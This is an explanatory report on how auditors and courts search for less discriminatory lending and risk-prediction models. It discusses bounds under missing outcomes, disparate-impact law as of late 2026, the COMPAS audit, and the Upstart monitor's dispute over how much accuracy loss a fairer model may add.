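If loan officers used information that the data don't contain, the lender can still work out a range for the loss. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, ask the analyst to assume a limit on how far the default rate of unfunded applicants can differ from that of funded applicants with the same features. For example, the analyst might assume that the rate for unfunded applicants is between 1 and 1.5 times the rate for funded applicants.

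For the weak applicants in the example, the default rate among the unfunded would then be between 20% and 30%. Since 90% of them are unfunded, the rate for all weak applicants is between 20% and 29% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 30%). The new model's loss is therefore between 3% and 8% above the existing model's, which exceeds a 2% limit throughout the range.

That conclusion depends on the lower end of the range. If unfunded weak applicants would have defaulted at 18.2% or less, the new model would meet the limit. So a difference of less than two percentage points in a default rate that nobody observed determines whether the lender may use the model.

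Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 applications to the Commonwealth Bank, about a third of which the bank had funded. They trained a risk score on funded loans and calculated its performance on all applications.

| Measure | If unfunded applicants default at the same rate | If they may default more often |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (up to 2 times as often) |
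| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (up to 1.5 times as often) |

The upper end of the range for loss is 27% above the single estimate, which makes a 1% tolerance look very precise. The loss estimates themselves are odd, though, because only 2% of funded loans defaulted, and giving everyone a score of 2% would have a squared loss of about 0.02. So the estimates probably don't reflect the bank's real default rate, and the widths of the ranges may not either.

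Some comparisons between groups hold even after a fair allowance for unrecorded information. With no such allowance, the score's squared loss was 24% higher for applicants with below-median incomes than for those above the median. The two groups' ranges of possible loss began to overlap only when unfunded applicants could default up to 1.69 times as often as similar funded ones. An auditor who thinks a ratio of 1.69 is implausibly high can conclude that the disparity is real.

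The analyst still has to choose the multiple, and can't estimate it from data on funded loans. Rambachan and colleagues suggest two other sources of evidence. One is whether unfunded applicants defaulted on another product, such as a credit card. The other is a comparison of cases handled by more and less lenient decision makers, provided that the cases were assigned at random.

### Finding a better model whatever the missing outcomes are

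In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether a model can be improved at all. They measure the error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the groups' approval rates. They count another model as a less discriminatory alternative if it is no worse on any of these three measures and better on at least one. This is stricter than a limit on average loss, which would allow one group's error rate to rise if the other's fell.

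Their method makes no assumption about why applicants did or didn't receive funding. It fills in the missing outcomes in the way that most favours the existing model, by treating all its decisions about unfunded applicants as correct. If another model still has lower error rates for both groups and no larger gap, it is better whatever the true outcomes are. Liu and colleagues prove that if no set of missing outcomes would put the existing model on the frontier, a single alternative beats it under all of them.

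Suppose the existing model rejects a certain type of applicant, but loan officers used to fund 800 out of every 1,000 of them, and 720 repaid. Rejecting all 1,000 is wrong at least 720 times. Approving them all is wrong at most 280 times, counting the 80 who defaulted and assuming that all 200 unfunded applicants would have defaulted too. But if the officers had funded only 400 and 360 had repaid, the lender couldn't prove that approval was better. If all 600 unfunded applicants would have defaulted, approving everyone would be wrong 640 times and rejecting everyone only 360 times.

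In general, approving a type of applicant that the existing model rejects is certain to reduce errors only if more than half of all applicants of that type received loans and repaid them. At a bank that funds 44.9% of applications, the average type can't meet this condition. The method also requires every type to include some funded applicants who repaid and some who defaulted, so it wouldn't work for LendingClub's applicants below 660. It also counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally, which doesn't suit a lender whose bad loans cost six times what good loans earn.

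These results assume that the distribution of the observed data is known, but an auditor has only a sample. Liu and colleagues are still developing a statistical test for unrestricted selection. Their completed test assumes selection on observables and a funding probability strictly between zero and one for every type of applicant.

The test starts from the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. It gives each funded applicant a weight of one divided by the estimated probability of funding, so a funded weak applicant in the example would count ten times. It then estimates how far the existing model is from the frontier and compares that distance with what sampling error could produce. With a 5% significance level and a large enough sample, it wrongly reports an alternative at most 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied it to real lending data.

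### Lending to a random sample

A lender can make both assumptions true for future data by randomising some funding decisions. For example, it could use recorded features to set each applicant's probability of funding, keep every probability above zero, and then select applicants at random with those probabilities. Everyone who receives an offer would also have to accept it, or the lender would again be missing outcomes for reasons it can't see.

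Lending to weak applicants to estimate their default rate can be expensive. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad loan costs 6, lending to 100 applicants with a 20% default rate earns 80 and costs 120, a net loss of 40. The estimated default rate would have a standard error of four percentage points, too large to distinguish 18% from 20%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 loans, at a net loss of 640. A lender that finds this too expensive could loosen its tolerance or accept that it can't verify whether it meets the current one.

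## Can an auditor show that a disparity was avoidable?

An auditor can show that a disparity was avoidable by finding another model that performs about as well and has a smaller disparity. A plaintiff can win a disparate-impact case under US discrimination law in the same way. Such a model is usually easy to find once the auditor knows how people actually behaved, but showing that the firm could have found it beforehand is harder. In 2026, the federal government withdrew much of its support for disparate-impact claims in lending.

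### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe three steps that have been broadly similar in employment, housing and credit cases:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact, such as a lower approval rate for Black applicants.
2. The defendant shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
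3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with less disparate impact.

The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Nor does the court have to decide how large a gap is acceptable in general. At the third step it asks only whether the defendant could have had a smaller gap and still met its need, which is very close to accuracy-constrained optimisation. Coston and colleagues offer their loss limit as one way to formalise business necessity. With the defendant's existing model as the benchmark, the plaintiff needs a model f for which

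loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(benchmark) and |disparity(f)| < |disparity(benchmark)|.

An auditor can determine whether the class of models contains a less discriminatory alternative by minimising disparity within the loss limit. If the minimum is below the benchmark's disparity, the model that achieves it is such an alternative. If not, the plaintiff has to try another class of models or accept that the disparity may be unavoidable.

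Suppose a lender uses a model with a default rate of 2.4% and a gap of nine points. Model C on the menu of five has a default rate of 2.3% and a gap of five points, so the lender could have had a smaller gap and fewer defaults, and the plaintiff wins even if δ is zero. But if the lender uses model A, with a default rate of 2.0% and a gap of 12 points, every model with a smaller gap has more defaults. The plaintiff then needs a δ of at least 5% to rely on model B, 15% for C and 40% for D.

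### How much worse an alternative may perform

Courts and agencies have described the alternative in several ways, none of which includes a number.

| Wording | Source | Loss tolerance it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally effective" | Some employment cases and credit guidance | Zero |
| "Reasonably be achieved as well" | Federal credit rules until July 2026 | Zero or close to it |
| "Comparably effective" | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Small but above zero |
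| "Could be served" | The 2013 federal housing rule | Above zero, size unstated |

The Supreme Court used the strictest wording in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, a June 1989 employment case, when it required alternatives to be "equally effective". In 1991 Congress restored the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision, without saying what the law had been. Black and colleagues infer that an alternative doesn't have to perform identically and may involve some cost, but some lower courts have continued to require one that is "equally effective" or "equally valid".

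Even a tolerance of zero requires a numerical threshold in practice, because two equally good models will rarely have exactly the same measured loss on a sample. Black and colleagues count models as equal if their performance differs by less than a threshold that depends on the context. Upstart and its monitor later disagreed about what the threshold should be.

The credit wording comes from the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the old text. A practice with a discriminatory effect could be lawful if the lender's legitimate aim could not "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less discriminatory way. "As well" suggests that the alternative must perform no worse. "Reasonably" probably limits the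 effort and expense a lender has to accept, so an equally accurate model that was prohibitively expensive to run wouldn't count as an alternative.

Regulators have sometimes expected lenders to give up revenue. Honda's and Toyota's finance companies let car dealers add a markup to customers' interest rates. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found this discriminatory and identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the companies' interest income. Black and colleagues treat these cases only as a clue to what regulators would accept, because the bureau did not formally present the policies as less discriminatory alternatives.

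"Could be served" is a looser standard than "equally effective", because a practice can serve a need without serving it quite as well as another. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rejected "equally effective" partly because many housing practices are hard to quantify. That reason is weak for a mortgage model with a measured default rate, so a lender could reasonably argue for a tighter tolerance.

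The outcome for a lender using model A could depend on the wording. The lender would be protected under "equally effective", but it might have to adopt B under "comparably effective", or C under "could be served". An auditor should therefore start with a tolerance of zero, because an alternative at least as accurate as the existing model meets the performance requirement in every version.

### The COMPAS audit

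Coston and colleagues demonstrated this kind of audit on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. COMPAS uses up to 137 features, and its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the model secret. The researchers instead used data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida.

The researchers searched a very simple class of models, logistic regressions based on a defendant's age and number of prior offences, including squared terms. Earlier research had found that models using age and criminal history performed about as well as COMPAS. They used half of the data to look for the smallest and largest gaps among models whose loss was within 1% of COMPAS's, then measured those gaps on the other half. Each number in the table is the average score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants.

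| Defendants compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

The smallest gap for all defendants is negative because the search minimised the signed difference. The model with that gap gives Black defendants an average score 0.06 lower than white defendants. An auditor wouldn't recommend it as the fairest model, but it shows that a gap of zero is possible. Applying it to a random two-thirds of defendants, and the model with the gap of 0.120 to the rest, gives an average gap of zero and still meets the loss limit.

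COMPAS's gaps exceed the minimums by 11 to 25 points, and the standard errors of these differences are below two points. This is strong evidence that simple models could have predicted reoffending in these data about as well as COMPAS did, with much smaller gaps. Coston and colleagues call COMPAS's disparate impact "unjustified" in this sense.

They also emphasise that COMPAS's gaps exceed even the maximums. Among people who reoffended, however, COMPAS's gap exceeds the maximum by only 3.1 points, with a standard error of about two points if the two estimates are independent, so the difference could be due to chance. COMPAS can exceed the true maximums only because it is outside the class of models they searched. A model in that class would meet a limit set from its own loss, so its gap could not exceed the largest in the set. The comparison therefore covers only formulas based on age and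 prior offences. That doesn't weaken the case that COMPAS's gap was avoidable, because an alternative need not resemble the model it replaces.

The three minimums cannot all be right, though. In these data, a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants had a recorded reoffence. A model that gives Black defendants higher average scores both among people who reoffended and among people who didn't must therefore give them a higher average overall, provided that it scores reoffenders higher than non-reoffenders. But the search over all defendants found a good model that scores Black defendants six points lower on average. That model must score them lower in at least one outcome group, which contradicts the positive minimums for both. Either the figure of −0.060 is wrong or the searches within the outcome groups missed models with smaller gaps.

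Coston and colleagues conclude from the positive minimums that it may be impossible to eliminate those two gaps without losing accuracy, but the table doesn't support that conclusion. If the searches missed better models, COMPAS's gaps were even more avoidable than the audit suggests.

Other limits come from the data. ProPublica's dataset contains no information about defendants who remained in jail, so the researchers couldn't calculate their scores or outcomes. They also didn't adjust for how long other defendants had been jailed before release, which amounts to assuming that time in jail doesn't affect reoffending. COMPAS rates risk from 1 to 10, so the size of its gap depends partly on how an auditor converts those ratings into probabilities.

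The alternative models also had an advantage over COMPAS because they were trained on data about the later behaviour of defendants in the same county, which COMPAS's developers did not have when they built it. The audit therefore shows that someone with the Broward County data could have avoided the gap, but it does not establish that Northpointe could have.

### A duty to search

In the usual three-step test, the plaintiff has to find a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues argue that a firm using an algorithm should have to look for one before deploying it, because equally accurate models can distribute their errors differently between groups. A model that rejects 80 good applicants from the protected group and 20 from the comparison group is as accurate as one that rejects 50 from each. A firm that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the more even split, so it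 is unlikely to arrive at the smallest gap by chance.

The firm is also much better placed to search. It has the data and the modelling software, and it already compares many candidate models to find an accurate one. Measuring each candidate's disparity too adds little work. A plaintiff may have none of these resources. Black and colleagues conclude that a model with a disparate impact is hardly "necessary" if the firm could have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. They would make the firm prove at the second step that it had made a reasonable search. The plaintiff could still present an alternative that the firm had overlooked.

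This proposal has some precedent. Soon after the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, a federal appeals court in *Robinson v. Lorillard* required an employer to show that it had no acceptable alternative. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the search for alternatives as the plaintiff's job, but only in passing, and some later courts still expected employers to consider them. In 2013 HUD left the burden with plaintiffs, reasoning that neither side should have to prove a negative. A duty to search largely avoids that problem, because the firm has to prove only that it looked for alternatives.

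The argument is less helpful about how much improvement to expect. Black and colleagues accept that a search may not reduce disparity much, especially if the existing model makes few errors that could be redistributed. They point to the Upstart review as evidence that a fairly limited search can succeed. But if any reduction counted, almost every firm could be liable for failing to remove a hundredth of a point of disparity. A court would therefore need a minimum reduction in disparity as well as a maximum loss of accuracy.

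Firms could also make the duty easier to satisfy by adding performance requirements, since each one reduces the number of models that qualify. For this reason, Black and colleagues would make the firm justify its definition of performance. Some requirements are legitimate. A lender, for example, has good reason to limit the default rate among approved loans as well as average loss. The court would have to distinguish these from requirements that a lender adopted mainly to exclude alternatives.

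### Alternatives found in hindsight

In *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) also favour a reasonable search, but this is not independent support because Barocas co-wrote both papers. They identify four limits on what a search can achieve and offer a partial remedy for each.

A natural legal test would compare models' performance on the data the firm had when it built its model, and their disparity on the people it later scored. The firm knows few outcomes for the people it rejected, so performance is hard to measure on the later group, but anyone can compare approval rates. One statistical result is that a plaintiff can nearly always find a less discriminatory alternative under this test, because the plaintiff sees the later applicants before choosing a model and the firm doesn't.

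Suppose 100 equally accurate models all have a long-run gap of eight points. In any one year, chance will make some of the measured gaps larger and others smaller. A plaintiff with that year's data can pick a model that happened to have a gap of six points, but the firm could not have known in advance which model that would be.

Measuring both performance and disparity on the firm's original data would remove this advantage, but a plaintiff could then choose a model that fits those data almost perfectly and would predict poorly for anyone else. A sensible firm avoids such models, so it would be penalised for good practice.

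Laufer and colleagues therefore propose judging the firm by how it searched for a model. If it trains several models in the same way, it should choose the one with the best combination of performance and disparity on the data it has, since it can't be expected to know what later data will show. The plaintiff can still object that the firm's data came from the wrong population, such as another country, or that a more complex type of model would have done better. A court would have to decide those questions case by case.

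One experiment tested a simple version of this search on Adult, the census dataset. The researchers trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, either on resampled data or with different random seeds. They then repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 models, chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people, and tested it on another set. Utility here is the share of qualified people selected, minus a penalty for unqualified people selected. Changes are relative to the average of the models drawn.

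| Model and method | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility | Choice had the smallest gap of 100 on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% of the time |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant, so a search that takes little compute can produce improvements that hold for new people from the same population. Utility also rose for random forests, but it fell significantly for logistic regression, which isn't surprising because the search had no loss limit. A plaintiff who had to show equal effectiveness couldn't rely on the logistic regression model.

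On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the original gap was small, the search did not significantly reduce the gap. It picked the model that had the smallest gap on new people 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, about as often as choosing one of the 100 models at random.

Even when the search worked, it often rejected a model that later turned out to have a smaller gap than the chosen one. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model might be evidence against a firm that knew the model was less discriminatory. Both positions can be right if the court judges the firm by the results it had when it chose. A lender would then have to explain why it ignored a measured four-point improvement, but not why it rejected the same model when its measured gap looked larger.

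Such a record protects the firm only if the results come from data it did not use to train the models. Otherwise the firm could report a large reduction in disparity that disappears once a model is in use. The test that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026 allows for sampling error, but no test on old data can rule out that later applicants will differ.

### When accuracy requires a gap

The second limit is mathematical. If two groups repay at different rates, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve them at different rates. It could close that gap only by making some decisions it knew to be wrong.

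Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 900 people in the comparison group and 800 in the protected group would repay. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad loan costs 6, a lender that makes perfect decisions earns 1,700 and leaves a gap of ten percentage points between the groups' approval rates. The lender could close the gap by rejecting 100 good applicants from the comparison group, which costs 100, or by approving 100 future defaulters from the protected group, which costs 600. The most it can earn with no gap is therefore 1,600.

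Laufer and colleagues prove the general version. They define utility as the share of repayers approved minus λ times the share of defaulters approved, so perfect decisions have a utility of 1. A set of decisions with no gap and at least the existing model's utility is possible if and only if the existing utility is no higher than

U* = 1 − min[n₀/n₊, λn₁/n₋] × (difference in repayment rates).

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of applicants in the comparison and protected groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers who would repay and default. The first term in the brackets is for rejecting good applicants from the comparison group, and the second is for approving future defaulters from the protected group. In the example, λ is 6 × 300/1,700, or about 1.06, and U* is 1,600/1,700, or about 0.94. Above that threshold, some gap must remain. A lender earning 1,650 could not reduce the gap below five points.

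Few lenders come close to this limit. One that approved 1,500 of the repayers and 50 of the defaulters would earn 1,200, so it could not claim that its gap was mathematically unavoidable. But the plaintiff can't use the result to prove that a workable alternative exists, because the best decisions with no gap require knowing who will repay, and no real model has that information.

### Whether the search is too hard

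The third limit is computational. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into 50 types and must approve or reject everyone of the same type. It has about 10¹⁵ possible approval rules. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any of these has a smaller gap and at least the same utility is NP-complete, even if the lender knows exactly how likely each type is to repay. No known efficient method solves every problem of this kind. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

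This would be a weak excuse for a firm's poor search. Laufer and colleagues also give an efficient method that comes close to the smallest possible gap when the firm knows those probabilities. If the lender can make random decisions within a type, the problem becomes a linear program, and an optimal solution needs random decisions for at most two types. Gillis and colleagues' solver also finished most of its audits within an hour, so the worst case does not show how hard ordinary cases are.

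These methods don't help a firm that has too little data to estimate the probabilities. Laufer and colleagues think a firm that misses an alternative is more likely to have lacked information than computing power. A court should therefore be more interested in what data the firm collected than in how much computing power it used.

### Alternatives that leave borrowers worse off

The last limit is that a model can pass the legal test and still make consumers in both groups worse off. The test protects the firm's business needs and compares the groups, but it does not measure consumers' welfare.

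Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants in the comparison group and 500 of 1,000 in the protected group. An alternative model rejects 140 more people in the comparison group, of whom 120 would have repaid, and 70 more in the protected group, of whom 60 would have repaid. The lender loses 180 good loans and avoids 30 defaults. Each default would have lost six times what a good loan earns, so profit is unchanged, while the gap in approval rates falls from 20 percentage points to 13.

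If a default harms a borrower twice as much as a successful loan benefits them, the comparison group loses 120 − 40 = 80 and the protected group loses 60 − 20 = 40. The alternative is less discriminatory by the usual definition, but nobody in the protected group who couldn't get a loan before can get one now.

Laufer and colleagues would require an alternative to benefit consumers too. Testing this requires only a rough estimate of how much a default harms a borrower. If that harm is λ times the value of a successful loan, the total change for borrowers in the example is −180 + 30λ. This total is linear in λ, so an alternative that does no net harm at two values of λ does none at any value between them. An auditor who thinks a default costs borrowers between one and four times the value of a good loan needs to check only λ = 1 and λ = 4. It would be sensible to check the protected group separately,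 because gains for one group can hide losses for another.

### The law in late 2026

It is now uncertain whether an auditor's alternative model could support a federal claim about most loans other than mortgages. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. It issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The old regulation endorsed an "effects test" based on employment law, but the new one rejects that test.

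Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are a problem only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The word "advantaging" could worry a lender that chooses a model because it approves more Black applicants. It is unclear whether choosing between equally accurate models for that reason would count as using a proxy.

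The rule changes only the bureau's interpretation of the Act. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act, but would have to persuade a court to reject the bureau's view, as NCLC explains.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis, and one of the plaintiffs' law firms, Relman Colfax, monitored Upstart. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule remains in force while the case continues. The written arguments run until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the case is likely to reach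 the Supreme Court eventually, and the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. It also challenges new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and on the ban on discouraging applicants (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

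Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, along with other loans secured on a home or used to improve one. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims under that Act still stands, but in January 2026 HUD proposed removing its disparate-impact rule (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*, 2026). Such claims would still be allowed without the rule, but its "could be served" wording would be gone, so courts would have to decide how well an alternative must perform.

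States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest Operations, a student lender, for $2.5 million. The state alleged, among other things, that the company's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general said in September they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending.

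The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A search for alternative models partly answers this objection, because the resulting model need not use race to score anyone. But the lender does use race to compare the models, so the objection still applies to the choice between them.

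## How much performance loss should be allowed?

Between 2020 and 2024, an outside monitor looked for a less discriminatory version of the lending model used by Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart had a precise measure of error and years of loan data, but it never agreed with the monitor on how much error a fairer model could add. Coston and colleagues had expected lenders to be able to state a tolerable loss easily.

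### How the monitorship began

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study of lenders that used data on applicants' education. The group argued that Upstart charged some people more because they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. In December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work voluntarily, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

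Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group, so that the average income for these colleges matched the average for the others.

The monitor's job was to find out whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative would keep the model's predictive power. In data for early 2021, Relman Colfax found an approval ratio below 0.90 only for Black applicants, and it was still below 0.90 a year later. No gap in interest rates reached the monitor's threshold. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know applicants' race, so the analysis used probabilities estimated from surnames and addresses. An applicant with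 a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group.

To find alternatives, the monitor removed different combinations of input variables, adjusted the settings that control training, and retrained the model each time. It would recommend an alternative only if the new model met these conditions:

- Its performance was not meaningfully worse than the existing model's.
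- It passed the other reasonable checks that a lender makes before using a model.
- It created no new significant disparity for another group and did not worsen an existing one.
- It did not predict risk meaningfully less accurately for another group.
- It reduced the disparity by a statistically significant amount, however small.

The dispute was about the first condition. In November 2021, the monitor said it was not yet ready to recommend a specific limit on performance loss. In September 2022, it proposed a way to calculate one.

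### The monitor's standard

Upstart's main performance measure, which the monitor called the Error Metric, combines errors in predicting default with errors in predicting early repayment. Lower values are better. Upstart keeps the formula and its model's average error confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a difference of ten points is large.

Upstart calculates this error by cross-validation. It divides its past borrowers at random into equal groups called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, and measures the error on the fold it left out. It repeats this until it has left out each fold once, then averages the errors. The error varies between folds because some folds happen to contain borrowers who are harder to predict.

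Relman Colfax used this variation to set the tolerance. With five folds, the standard error of the existing model's average was 10 points. If Upstart repeated the exercise with new borrowers of the same kind, the average would have a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the original and a 95% chance of falling within 20. The monitor called these ranges uncertainty intervals. It would accept an alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points above the existing model's, the upper end of the 68% interval.

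The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this range. When the company put its model into use, it knew that the error might be 10 points higher than expected and decided that the model would still meet its needs. It could hardly claim, then, that another model with an error in the same range would not meet them. The monitor compared this to "banding" in employment tests, where employers treat scores within a few points of each other as equal. Black and colleagues describe the interval as one way to decide when two models count as equivalent.

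A lender can accept uncertainty about a model's error and still object to a higher average error. Suppose the existing model's average error is 1,000 and its interval runs from 990 to 1,010. An alternative with an average of 1,010 would have an interval of about 1,000 to 1,020. If Upstart switched to it, the uncertainty would be the same but the average error would be 10 points higher. The monitor partly allowed for this by using the 68% interval instead of the 95% one, because an alternative near the edge of the wider interval would often perform outside it.

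### Upstart's standard

Upstart compares two models by evaluating both on the same folds, subtracting one model's error from the other's on each fold, and testing whether the average of at least 15 such differences could be due to chance. It generally adopts an update that is significantly more accurate than the current model, but it usually also requires an improvement of at least one point to justify the change.

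Upstart wanted to use the same direct comparison to judge less discriminatory alternatives. A hypothetical example with five folds shows how much the two standards can differ.

| Fold | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 965 | 5 |
| 2 | 980 | 986 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,020 | 1,026 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,040 | 1,047 | 7 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |
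| Standard error of the average | 14.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 |

The existing model's errors have a standard deviation of 31.6. Dividing this by the square root of five gives a standard error of 14.1, so the monitor's interval runs from about 986 to 1,014. The alternative model's average of 1,006 is well inside this interval, so the monitor would accept it.

The paired comparison leads to the opposite conclusion. Both models have low error on fold 1 and high error on fold 5, so subtracting one model's error from the other's removes most of the variation between folds. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.3. The average difference of 6 is therefore about 19 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.1 to 6.9. The folds share much of their training data, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger, but the alternative is clearly less accurate.

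Upstart's method is better for determining whether one model is more accurate than another. The monitor's interval describes how much one model's error varies between sets of borrowers, and most of that variation affects both models equally. But a clear difference can still be too small to matter. The six points in this example are 0.6% of the existing model's error, and the paired test doesn't show whether a lender would notice the effect on its business.

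### Why the test needs a margin

The standard statistical method for this problem is a non-inferiority test. The analyst chooses a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The new model passes if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version for comparing two models on the same data when the new one has an advantage that its accuracy doesn't reflect, such as lower cost. A smaller disparity would be another such advantage.

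With the confidence interval of 5.1 to 6.9 points, the result depends entirely on the margin:

- With a margin of 10 points, the alternative passes, because the whole interval is below 10.
- With a margin of 5 points, it fails, because the whole interval is above 5.
- With a margin of 6 points, it also fails, but only because the data can't rule out a larger loss. More data might change the result.

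The margin is another way of stating the loss tolerance. If the average error is 1,000, a margin of 10 points is the same as δ = 0.01. The test therefore handles the statistical uncertainty correctly, but it still requires a choice of tolerance, which Upstart and the monitor could not agree on.

Neither of their standards sets this number, and each has odd results. The monitor's tolerance depends on the noise in the measurement. With four times as many borrowers, the standard error of 14.1 in the example would fall to about 7, and with 16 times as many, to about 3.5. The alternative would then fail, although neither model had changed. A lender with little data would have the largest tolerance. The tolerance also depends on the number of folds. The monitor calculated that its 10-point interval for Upstart would shrink to about 5 points with 15 folds, though it thought this was probably too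 narrow because repeated divisions of the same borrowers are not independent.

A paired test without a margin can also be too lenient. If a lender accepts any alternative that is not significantly worse, one with 60 points of extra error would pass when the standard error of the difference was 40. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against treating a failure to find a difference as evidence that two methods are equal. With more data, the same rule would reject an alternative for a trivial loss. Requiring the alternative to be significantly better would achieve very little, because the lender would want to adopt such a model anyway.

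Measurement noise is a legitimate consideration in setting the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of two percentage points of accuracy, the smallest that its paired comparisons could test. A lender with similarly noisy data can't usefully choose a smaller margin. But noise only limits how small a loss the lender can test for, and the lender still has to decide how large a loss to accept.

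### Did the difference last?

The monitor also tested whether a loss of accuracy during development would continue once a model was in use. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and an alternative with smaller disparities for Black borrowers on about four years of loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on borrowers from the same period whom the monitor had left out of training, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the first quarter of 2019. When the monitor divided these later loans into five parts, the alternative was more accurate on two.

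This result suggests that a difference of several points may not last, perhaps because changing conditions cancel out the more accurate model's advantage. But it comes from one pair of models and one quarter of loans. Test data also leaked into the choice of variables, because the monitor decided which ones to remove from the alternative using Upstart's data up to early 2021, which included the loans it later used for testing. Relman Colfax said it was unclear whether this affected the results or in which direction. The leak affected the held-out borrowers as well as the later loans, so it doesn't obviously explain why the difference shrank. A lender could get cleaner evidence by choosing the variables from old data only and repeating the comparison over several later periods.

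### Two alternatives and what they would cost

The monitor found many alternatives to Upstart's full model, but most had too much extra error or did not improve approval ratios. It concentrated on two, Model 2 and Model 4. Model 2 improved Black applicants' approval ratio more than any other alternative within the 10-point limit. Model 4 would have raised every group's ratio to at least 90%, but it was outside the 68% interval.

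The monitor also estimated the effects on business. Upstart receives a fee when an applicant accepts a loan, while the banks and investors that fund the loans bear most of the losses if borrowers default or repay early.

| Change from existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error (points) | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
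| Their annual rate of return (percentage points) | −0.45 | −1.27 |

By these figures, each extra Error Metric point reduced the funders' expected profit by about 0.8% for both models. If that rate holds in between, an alternative at the edge of the monitor's 10-point interval would reduce their profit by about 8%, which few investors would consider equivalent performance. One at the edge of the 5-point interval would reduce it by about 4%.

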